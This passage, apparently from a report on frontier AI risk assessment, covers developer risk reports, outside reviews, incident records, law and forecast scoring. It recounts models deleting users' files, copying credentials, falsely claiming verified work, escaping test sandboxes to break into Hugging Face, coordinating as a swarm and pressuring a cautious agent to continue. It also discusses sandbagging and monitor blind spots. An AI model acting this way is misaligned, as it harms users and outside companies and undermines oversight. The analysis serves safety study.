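METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also examined the basis for the February rating on automated research. It noted that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6. Anthropic argued that a model that couldn't easily replace one of its entry-level researchers was very unlikely to automate research dangerously. Staff who use a model every day are well placed to judge it, but these 16 share tools and discuss the same results, so their answers are closer to those of one SaferAI discussion group than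 to those of 16 independent experts.

METR's review of the August misalignment assessment was more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

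thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises METR's position as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low. Agreement of this kind is modest support for the rating. A reviewer working from a developer's own report can find a bad inference, but has little chance of finding a bad measurement. The two assessments also share most of their evidence, so they are far from independent.

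METR had much better access when it assessed automated research, because Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the risk is high.

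Later reviews may be more independent. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without the company's approval, subject to limited redactions. These terms would let METR look for warning signs that Anthropic missed, which matters more for this assessment than another opinion on the written argument.

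Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to review the August report and gave it access to internal documents. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* reports that the model found the text mostly candid but made three criticisms: one part was more reassuring than the full record justified, a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly, and omitting the most informative incident weakened the public record. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published them.

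Mythos 5's criticisms are useful because people can check them against the documents. Its favourable comments are much weaker evidence, because it was one of the two models under assessment, and a version with strong covert capabilities would have had a clear incentive to call the report candid.

### Capability levels at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind organise their main frameworks around capability, not around one estimate of expected harm. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level in each area it tracks, such as cybersecurity, and then whether the safeguards are sufficient for that level. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards, and uses tests to give warning before a model reaches one. Anthropic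 has capability thresholds too, including the one for automated research, but its risk reports also estimate the danger that remains.

A capability level is easier to check, because a model that completes a difficult attack in a test has shown that it can. But capability levels are less informative about emergent tendencies. If two models are equally good at hacking and only one attacks systems without permission, they have the same capability level but pose different risks. Anthropic's method can give them different ratings, provided its staff can find out which one attacks without permission.

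## Recording the warning before deployment and tying it to a decision

Once a developer has rated a risk, someone has to write the warning down where the people who approve a release will read it, and decide in advance what to do if the rating turns out to be wrong. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most risk management standards include recording and reporting among the activities that run alongside every stage of the work, though they leave both out of their own review to keep it manageable.

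### What an entry contains

A good entry lets a colleague who took no part in the analysis understand the warning, compare it with later events and know what to do. This is a complete entry for the coding agent, with invented figures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | To get past an obstacle in its task, the agent permanently deletes data that nobody asked it to delete, or it misreads an instruction and does the same |
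| Harm | A customer loses critical records for good because the backups fail too |
| Evidence | No wrongful deletions in 10,000 test sessions. The tests relied on reading the agent's reasoning, so they could miss a tendency that doesn't appear there |
| Likelihood in the first year | 0.18% (range 0.02% to 2%, mainly judgement). With the deletion delay listed below, 0.08% (range 0.01% to 0.8%) |
| Severity | About $50 million for one customer, and irreversible |
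| Assumptions | 10% chance of the tendency; 30% chance that it then appears near critical systems; monitor fails in 80% of those cases; 0.4% chance of a destructive misreading; backups fail 5% of the time; 5% chance that this analysis is seriously flawed |
| Dissent | The forecasting lead puts the chance of the tendency at 3.6%, which makes the likelihood 0.11% |
| Owner | The head of agent engineering, who can withdraw the agent's deletion rights without further approval |
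| Safeguards | In place: a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning, and no access to backups. Not yet built: a 24-hour delay before any permanent deletion |
| What would change the rating | Any attempt to delete data outside the task, blocked or not; a failed backup test; new permissions; a new version of the model |
| Action then due | Withdraw deletion rights within an hour and reassess within five working days |
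| Decision, 1 December 2026 | Don't release, because the limit is 0.1%. Reconsider when tests show that the delay stops at least three-quarters of wrongful deletions |

The likelihood combines two causes. The tendency leads to a deletion with a probability of 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.80, or 2.4%, and a misread instruction adds 0.4%. The backups fail in 5% of those cases, so the chance of permanent loss is 0.14%. If the analysis is flawed, the company puts the chance of the loss at 1%, so the total is:

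0.0014 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00183, or 0.18%

A delay that stopped three-quarters of wrongful deletions would cut the 0.14% to 0.035% and the total to about 0.08%. The possible flaw would then account for more than half of the remaining risk.

Dissent is easy to lose when staff combine several estimates into one. In this case the forecasting lead's lower figure is still just above the limit, so both sides can agree to hold the agent back. If her figure had been 0.09%, the person making the decision would have needed to know that the outcome depended on a disagreement between colleagues. Outside reviewers can dissent too. METR (2026) found that the evidence in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 was generally clear, but criticised the strength of the reasoning in several places. Because METR published its review, readers can weigh those objections alongside Anthropic's rating.

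Somebody has to be able to notice the observations that would change the rating. "Signs of misalignment" is too vague, but somebody can see an attempt to delete files outside the task in a deletion log. A single blocked attempt should be enough to trigger action, because it would confirm the tendency. If there were then a 30% chance of another attempt near critical systems, and the monitor had the same 35% chance of missing it as in the Bayesian network, the total would go back up to about 0.18%, even with the delay in place.

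The action needs a deadline and an owner with the authority to carry it out. Otherwise, the staff who notice the attempt would have to argue about what to do with the agent while it was still running on customers' systems.

### Triggers in Anthropic's reports

A real list of triggers appears in Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. It pairs the claims that support the rating with observations that could undermine them. These are five of the pairs:

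| Claim | Observation that could undermine it |
|---|---|
| The alignment tests can detect dangerous goals | A model that has already been through the tests attempts an extremely misaligned action |
| The model isn't hiding its abilities | Its scores on risky tasks peak early in fine-tuning and then slowly fall, with no harmless explanation |
| Monitoring makes the model's behaviour visible | Fewer than 25 technical staff can meaningfully see what it does in a setting where one of the pathways applies |
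| Safeguards outside the model still work | A new model scores above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage |
| Progress is gradual | A new model goes through at least five times as many rounds of reinforcement learning (training by reward) as the last one |

Several of these are specific enough for an outsider with access to check. Others, such as a "significant improvement" in reasoning, take more judgement, although Anthropic gives a benchmark of at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace.

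Anthropic treats the observations on this list as reasons to doubt that the assessment still applies, unless further investigation resolves the doubt. For a newly trained model, it suggests repeating some of the tests. It sets no deadline for the investigation and doesn't require staff to restrict the model in the meantime.

Anthropic's April update on Claude Mythos Preview has a section on observations that could change the assessment, but it does not list any. The section keeps the February list's opening paragraph, which warns that many findings could make key parts of the analysis inapplicable to a future model. It adds that Anthropic would probably redo the analysis for training runs that could change the rating. This promise is useful, but it does not let anyone outside the company tell whether a reassessment is overdue. The list would have been more valuable in April than in February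 because Anthropic was reporting a higher risk from a more autonomous model.

### Where developers record warnings

The same warning may appear in several documents with different readers:

| Record | When the developer writes it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal register | When staff first assess the behaviour | Staff who build, test and approve the model |
| Review before internal deployment | Before staff start using the model | Safety reviewers and the executives who decide |
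| System card | With each public release | Everyone |
| Risk report | Periodically, every three to six months at Anthropic | Everyone, apart from redacted passages |
| Report to a regulator | On a legal schedule or after an incident | Officials, often in confidence |

The review before internal deployment is the easiest to neglect because no customer is waiting for it. But staff may give a model access to the company's code and servers months before release, and a system card would come too late to warn them. Anthropic's periodic risk reports partly fill this gap because they cover models that the company uses only internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides safeguards by stage. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely in internal use, and adds protection against misuse at scale at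 release.

In its April update, Anthropic gives two reasons for redacting text from public versions: publishing it could help people misuse the model, or it would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. Anthropic's technical staff and some outside reviewers can read the redacted passages.

Jackson and colleagues recommend this kind of tiered disclosure. For the coding agent, the company could reasonably keep the monitor's exact miss rate out of the public version, because an attacker could use it. It should still publish the rating and disclose that the tests and the monitor share a weakness. If the company described the two safeguards as independent in the public entry but recorded the shared weakness internally, customers would rely on protection that the company knew was weaker than it looked.

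### Duties in California, New York and the European Union

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require an independent audit.

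SB 53 also covers a company's internal use of its models. The company's framework must address the risk that a model gets around oversight during that use. The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it gives the office in writing. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

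Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include catastrophic harm, and a loss of control that injures or kills someone. Companies must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

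The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to managers who can deal with it. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 would probably not cover the coding agent's worst outcome, a $50 million loss with no injuries, because the law's threshold for damage is $1 billion. It might cover an agent that deceived its developer to avoid monitoring, but only if that behaviour pointed to a much larger danger. A company that records only what SB 53 requires would therefore have no record of a fault that could ruin one of its customers.

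New York's RAISE Act is similar to the California law but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act's main duties take effect on 1 January 2027.

Since August 2025, European Union law has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Measure 3.3 of the Code covers risk modelling, and a separate measure covers estimates of likelihood and severity. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that researchers don't agree on which methods qualify. Two companies could therefore follow the same measure and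 produce estimates that can't be compared.

The Code is more specific about reporting. A company that signs it gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model when it puts the model on the market. The company has to justify accepting the model's risks and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which comes close to requiring a list of triggers. But the report is due at market release, so a model that a company uses only internally may never need one.

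Under the Code, companies must first report an incident within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five if it is a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten if it causes a death and fifteen if it causes other serious harm. They must also use qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when they can't find any. The Code's signs of a healthy risk culture include telling staff about whistleblower protection every year and not retaliating against whistleblowers.

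SB 53 and the Code both leave companies to define their own risk thresholds, and neither sets a numerical limit. A company can therefore comply even if its record would justify stopping under another company's thresholds.

### Limits, thresholds and precaution

The coding company's limit is 0.1%, and staff have to decide which estimate to compare with it. With the delay in place, the central estimate is 0.08% and the top of the range is 0.8%. The company would therefore release the agent only if staff used the central estimate.

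The stricter rule fits the advice of Jackson and colleagues to use upper-end estimates, but applying it to a very wide range could block almost any release. A reasonable compromise is to use the average, including an allowance for flaws and missing causes, and to require better evidence if the range extends far beyond the limit. Staff should choose the rule before they see the result, as in standard risk management, where the company sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage.

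Capability thresholds avoid the need to estimate a probability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level in one of these areas could make an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI won't deploy it without sufficient safeguards. A model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented kind of danger, so it also needs safeguards during development.

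According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protection. The company's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the process. This is clearer than leaving the decision to whoever runs the release, but the people who can overrule a warning also have a commercial interest in the product.

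A threshold can only trigger action on what it measures. OpenAI tracks a capability only if tests can measure it and it could lead to harm above the framework's very high severity threshold. It lists deception and sabotage of safeguards separately, as research topics. If OpenAI finds that a High or Critical model tends to undermine safeguards, it must show that its safeguards are sufficient despite that tendency. A tendency to delete customers' data would not meet the severity threshold, and a model with modest abilities that had this tendency would not reach any of the capability levels.

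Tests often leave a company unsure whether a model has reached a threshold. Precaution means treating the model as if it had. Suppose treating a model as Critical costs $200 million in delays, and releasing a Critical model with ordinary safeguards would cause $10 billion in harm on average. If the extra precautions would prevent all of that harm, they are worth the cost whenever the chance that the model is Critical exceeds:

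$200 million ÷ $10 billion = 2%

A company with a 10% estimate should therefore take the precautions, even though the model is probably below the threshold. OpenAI's framework applies similar caution to models that might deliberately underperform in tests. Under the framework, assessors should find a method that overcomes the underperformance, or else use a conservative upper bound for the model's real ability.

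### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied this kind of precaution to GPT-6 Astra while the model was still unreleased. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests and assessments by experts. A model is Critical in this area if, with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

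OpenAI immediately tightened security for the Astra model and paused any internal work on it that didn't yet meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and testing.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a monitoring system that is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Pausing when in doubt is the right default when an agent could do irreversible damage while the teams investigate. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models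 it watches.

Not every delay in August was due to the threshold. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, an incident that didn't involve Astra. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, classified Astra as Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of how well models write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment, it built an attack that broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer.

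The precaution gave OpenAI 25 more days of stricter controls than it would have had if it had waited to confirm the capability. This is the clearest example so far of a developer acting on a serious possibility before it had proof.

It is less clear that OpenAI did what its framework required. For Critical cyber capability, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused the work that fell short of its new controls and continued the rest. That may have been enough if those controls amounted to a Critical standard, but none of the three posts sets out the standard separately. OpenAI could also argue that the rule didn't apply until it had confirmed Critical capability, though waiting for confirmation would defeat much of the purpose of being cautious.

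The case for release depended on Astra's behaviour as well as its capabilities. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, along with tempting opportunities to break into surrounding systems. Without production safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra is less inclined to break into systems, unless it recognised that it was being tested. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can keep trying until one request succeeds, so OpenAI added other safeguards and at first limited the most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers.

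On 20 September, another incident tested OpenAI's ability to stop a model quickly. A research model in training exploited a configuration fault to get around its network restrictions and gain limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's Chinese-language article *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch. If a record requires staff to withdraw access within an hour, they need a similar control to do it.

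### Can companies be trusted to act on their own records?

A company might publish its warnings and carry on as before. thezvi credits Anthropic for volunteering alarming facts in its August report, but disclosure alone doesn't make a model safer. In its February risk report, Anthropic concluded that continuing to develop and deploy its models passed a cost-benefit test for society, because the risks were low and its position let it do potentially beneficial work. The same argument could justify continuing after almost any assessment that rated the risks low.

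Disclosure still helps, because outsiders can't object to a risk they don't know about. But a reader should also check whether the record could have changed a decision. The entry for the coding agent, for example, blocks its release until a particular safeguard works. If a company's entries have never led it to delay a release, restrict a model or fund a new safeguard, it is probably using them as publicity.

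Companies can also rewrite the rules that their records are supposed to trigger. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise its framework, 11 days after finding that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, connects the change to Astra's approach to that threshold. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, considered an earlier revision, from 2025, clearer than its predecessor but not much of a commitment, because it didn't specify how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is also concerned that Anthropic can change the policy behind its risk reports at any time, so readers mostly have to trust the company.

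Some revisions are improvements. OpenAI learned in the summer of 2026 that training and testing could themselves be dangerous, so it needed to update rules it had written mainly for deployment. A company can reduce suspicion about a revision by judging any model already under assessment by both the old and new rules and publishing both results. California law provides a weaker check. It allows a large developer to lower its standards, but the developer must publish any material change to its framework, with its reasons, within 30 days.

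Lawyers may worry that a written warning will help someone sue. If the coding agent destroyed a customer's records, the entry would show that the company had foreseen the possibility, estimated the risk and known that its monitor was weak. Staff who expect this may write vague warnings or none.

Recording a warning can expose a company to legal risk, but so can staying silent. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. An honest estimate that later proves wrong is therefore safer than a reassuring one that contradicts the company's own register. A dated entry can also show that the company took reasonable care, if it acted on what it wrote. An entry that recommended a deletion delay would help the company in court if it had built the delay, but would be among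 the strongest evidence against it if it had released the agent without one.

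## Checking recorded warnings against what happened

Developers' written warnings can be compared with what their models later did in the summer of 2026. In July, users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported lost files and databases, and agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic also found that its models had got into outside systems during tests. The GPT-5.6 complaints provide the best check, because OpenAI had published a specific warning less than three weeks before they spread.

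### The warning about GPT-5.6 Sol

Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can run on it. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, when only a small group of partners could use the models, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July. OpenAI warned that Sol went beyond users' intentions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, but said the absolute rates were low. thezvi quoted the warning and its examples in *GPT-5.6* before the general release, which shows that OpenAI didn't add them after users complained.

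The evidence came partly from a test in which OpenAI put a user's changes among the files for a coding task. The model had to do the task without overwriting those changes.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and did the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

OpenAI described Sol's score as slightly lower and its performance as still strong. If the score is the share of tasks without an overwrite, failures rose from 12% to 17%, an increase of about 40%. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful. With Sol, it tried to train that caution into the model instead, so that the model could work with less supervision.

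OpenAI also had both models continue past coding sessions from its own staff, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then graded the final turn for severity, from 0 to 4. Most of the misbehaviour was minor, such as claiming more success than the model had achieved. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI had never seen Sol reach level 4.

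Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real use by its staff. It gave three examples:

- A user approved the deletion of three named virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others, stopped their active processes and deleted working folders, possibly losing unsaved work.
- Sol edited a research draft to claim that it had computed and verified an equation, which it hadn't.
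- Sol searched a computer for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine without permission.

OpenAI advised people to supervise the agent, especially on long tasks. thezvi replied that users increasingly don't supervise such work, and that leaving it unsupervised is the point of having an agent.

He also disputed that the rates were low. From OpenAI's chart, he put serious cases of getting around restrictions at 0.25%, or 2,500 in a million tasks, so "low absolute rates" could still mean a steady stream of angry users. OpenAI graded only the final turn of each replayed session, so the risk over a whole session could be higher. If 0.25% applied to every turn independently, a session of 20 turns would have about a 5% chance of at least one such action.

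### The deletions in July

The best-known complaints came from three developers. According to *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026), Matt Shumer lost what he called "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac. Bruno Lemos lost the contents of a live database, and his screenshot showed a message from the model saying that it had run destructive tests by mistake. Joey Kudish, who had backups, said Sol finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he hadn't requested, which deleted files from his home folder.

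OpenAI confirmed part of this. On 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, whom Slashdot identifies as the engineering lead for Codex, said in a statement reproduced in Willison (2026) that the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions. He said the deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access to their computers and turned off its protections. To create a temporary folder, the model would try to redirect the setting that identifies the user's home folder, and would then delete the real home folder by mistake.

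This explanation fits Shumer's account, since he acknowledged using full-access mode. It doesn't obviously fit the case of Lemos's database, which the model apparently cleared by running tests. Ticong reports that nobody had confirmed a single flaw behind all three cases. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists the deletions in its incident database as *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*. But AI software wrote the entry's summary and classification from news articles, so the entry is not independent confirmation.

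OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare but accepted that they shouldn't happen even with the protections off, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. It promised more safeguards, clearer documentation and a post-mortem. By 20 August, OpenAI had changed Codex, the software around the model, so that a deletion command checks its target first, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relays The Decoder's reporting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) described an update for ChatGPT on 6 August, when Codex was still using the July version of Sol.

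OpenAI could have added that check in June. Its first example was about deleting the wrong machines, and it also gave unapproved deletion as an example of level 3. The warning was specific enough to suggest a technical safeguard, but OpenAI's main advice to users was to watch the agent themselves.

### Why the complaints give no rate

Calculating how often a model deletes files requires the number of deletions and the number of sessions, and the complaints give neither. Suppose a model has run 10 million coding sessions and five people have posted about lost files. If everyone affected posted, the rate is one in 2 million sessions. If only one in 200 did, the model has deleted files in 1,000 sessions, or one in 10,000. Some people also blame the model for their own mistakes, and a viral complaint prompts others to come forward.

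The number of sessions was also changing quickly. The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling Sol's growth "insane" on 14 July. More complaints in the second week than in the first could therefore mean only that there were more users. The newspaper also says that many other factors affect how an agent behaves, and that there was no statistically reliable evidence that the model was to blame.

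The complaints also don't show that Sol was worse than its predecessors, which was the warning's central claim. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of the earlier GPT-5.4 says they asked Codex to remove unnecessary files from one project and it deleted about 700 GB from across the drive. Nobody has verified that account either, but it is a reason not to assume that the first viral complaints about Sol describe the first deletions. A fair comparison would need both models to do similar work with the same permissions, as in OpenAI's replayed sessions.

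OpenAI had therefore anticipated the right kind of behaviour, but the July complaints can't confirm its claim that the behaviour was rare. The complaints also point to accidents, which OpenAI's measurements may have missed. It identified misalignment by reading the model's reasoning, and a model that deletes the wrong folder by accident may show no sign of intending to overstep. In the coding example, the company gave overstepping and misreading separate branches. A developer that measures only overstepping could get that rate right and still underestimate how much data its users will lose.

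### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with safeguards reduced to see their full abilities. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. Some agents tried to cheat by looking for solutions online. They escaped their isolated test environments through weaknesses in internal software that the environments shared, and ended up breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to Sol. Sol agents also took part, and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

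OpenAI had already recorded several of the contributing factors in the GPT-5.6 card. It described Sol as overly persistent, particularly when it reasoned for a long time, and prone to getting around restrictions. It also reported metagaming, reasoning about how a grader will score the work instead of only about the task. Sol did this more than GPT-5.5, and especially often on coding tasks that were impossible to complete.

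All three appeared in the incident. Before July, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved. Many of the agents already had the correct answer, but they had read about the public version of the grader and believed they also had to prove they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's own version didn't check this. The agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days, although doing so could not raise their scores.

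OpenAI had not described in the system card how these factors could combine to harm an outside company. It had written that Sol and Terra could not carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets without human help. That may have been true of each agent in the tests OpenAI ran. But a group of agents that shares discoveries can do more than any one of them, and a different model was mainly responsible. That model had no public system card because OpenAI never planned to release it.

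OpenAI had seen earlier signs. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes another unreleased model, which OpenAI had told to keep its test results private. The model got onto the internet and published them. OpenAI withdrew it, improved its safeguards and put it back into internal use, but didn't make the episode public until at least ten weeks later.

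In late May, an internal team also saw an agent use an unauthorised message board and gain internet access. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and the security team began repairs the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response didn't know the message board existed or understand its importance. The repairs happened to erase the board, but the tests resumed and agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July. The break-in at Hugging Face began two days later with login credentials that one of the agents had found and shared.

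An internal register entry could have helped here if it had listed "agents in separate tests communicate" as an observation that required a pause. The team that saw the activity in May would then have had someone to tell, and the staff handling the outage in July would have had a reason to look for it. This is easy to write in hindsight, but OpenAI didn't need to predict the attack on Hugging Face to treat unexpected internet access from an isolated test as a reason to stop.

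Both the model and its surroundings failed. The agents had a way out, impossible tasks with no safe way to give up, and too little monitoring. But some agents recognised that they were probably exceeding their authority and carried on. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that attempts to probe the test environment had become more common, and that training had then reinforced them.

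Testing different models in the same surroundings can help separate the two causes. OpenAI did this in its later tests of Astra. Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems, although Sol often did. Unless Astra recognised the tests, the difference must come mostly from the models. Better isolation would still have protected Hugging Face from either model.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July. It locked away the research model's weights, delayed large training runs, isolated its test environments more strictly and put much more computing power into reading its models' reasoning. It also used what it had learned from the investigation to improve its monitor, which then found warning signs in old training records. That is a weak test, because the monitor's designers already knew what to look for. A better test would check whether the monitor catches a kind of misbehaviour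 that nobody has described to it.

### Cooperation and conflict among the agents

OpenAI trains some models to divide work among several agents that communicate through a tool. Most of the agents in these tests didn't have that tool and were supposed to work alone. OpenAI believes the habit of cooperating spread from the training in which it was allowed. The cooperation often started when an agent left a note for its own later use. Another agent would find the note and infer that both could exchange messages there.

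The agents then began to specialise. Some looked for software flaws, others looked for credentials, and others coordinated the work. They offered expertise in exchange for help. Some stopped their own tasks and gathered access and information that might help what they called the "swarm". When one agent asked the rest to wait while it prepared to copy a dataset, others reasoned that they should respect the request.

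The agents also interfered with each other. One reported that another agent's programs were blocking its work and that requests to pause had gone unanswered. In a more worrying case, an agent stopped to avoid doing unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that the agents didn't consistently distrust goals from other agents, so one badly behaved agent could influence several cautious ones.

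For a probability tree, the most important consequence is that the agents' failures weren't independent. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment. There is a 63% chance that at least one escapes, whether or not they communicate. If they work alone, about one will escape on average, but if the first to succeed tells the others how, all 1,000 might. Someone who tests one agent at a time could therefore estimate the probability of an escape correctly and still miss most of the harm.

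### Anthropic's breaches

Anthropic also had a partial warning, because its April update on Claude Mythos Preview recorded reckless workarounds. It later reported incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during tests. In both cases, a model did too much to complete its task. But the six pathways in the April update were mostly about undermining safety research or escaping the company's control, so an attack on an outsider during an ordinary test did not clearly fit any of them.

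Here, too, part of the failure lay outside the models, because a cybersecurity test should not be able to reach a real company, however the model behaves. To judge the model's share of the failure, an investigator would look at what it did after seeing evidence that the target was real. Attacking a convincing imitation as instructed is part of the test, but a model that notices a real company's name and continues has shown the tendency that Anthropic described in April, with a more serious result.

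After the incidents, Anthropic raised its overall rating to "low".

### Scoring a forecast

Checking whether a forecaster's 1% estimates are well calibrated takes many forecasts. If 100 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none happens and about a 2% chance that four or more do, so four or more would be good evidence that the estimates were too low. But if the true chance of each event were 3%, four or more would happen only about 35% of the time. Even 100 forecasts would therefore usually be too few to show that a forecaster had understated every risk by a factor of three.

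A single event can't refute a 1% estimate, but it should make people less confident in it. Suppose a company is 90% confident that an event's probability is 1%, and 10% confident that it is 10%. If the event happens, the company's confidence in the 1% estimate should fall to 47%.

Scoring rules turn such comparisons into numbers. The Brier score is the squared error of the forecast, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both. These are the scores when the event happens:

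| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.2 |

When a harm occurs, the log score penalises a forecast of 0.01% twice as heavily as one of 1%, whereas the Brier score penalises the two almost equally. The log score is therefore better for rare harms, where the worst mistake is to dismiss something that then happens. It gives a forecast of exactly zero an infinite penalty if the harm occurs, which is harsh but discourages forecasters from giving zero.

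Catastrophes are too rare to score in this way, but the behaviours that could lead to them are not. OpenAI forecast that graders would find a violation of its harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 of Sol's conversation turns in ChatGPT, which it could check within weeks. It has already compared simulations of GPT-5.5 with that model's real use, and the typical error was a factor of 1.2 for banned content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure how realistic the simulations are, which isn't quite the same as how well they predict a new model's behaviour.

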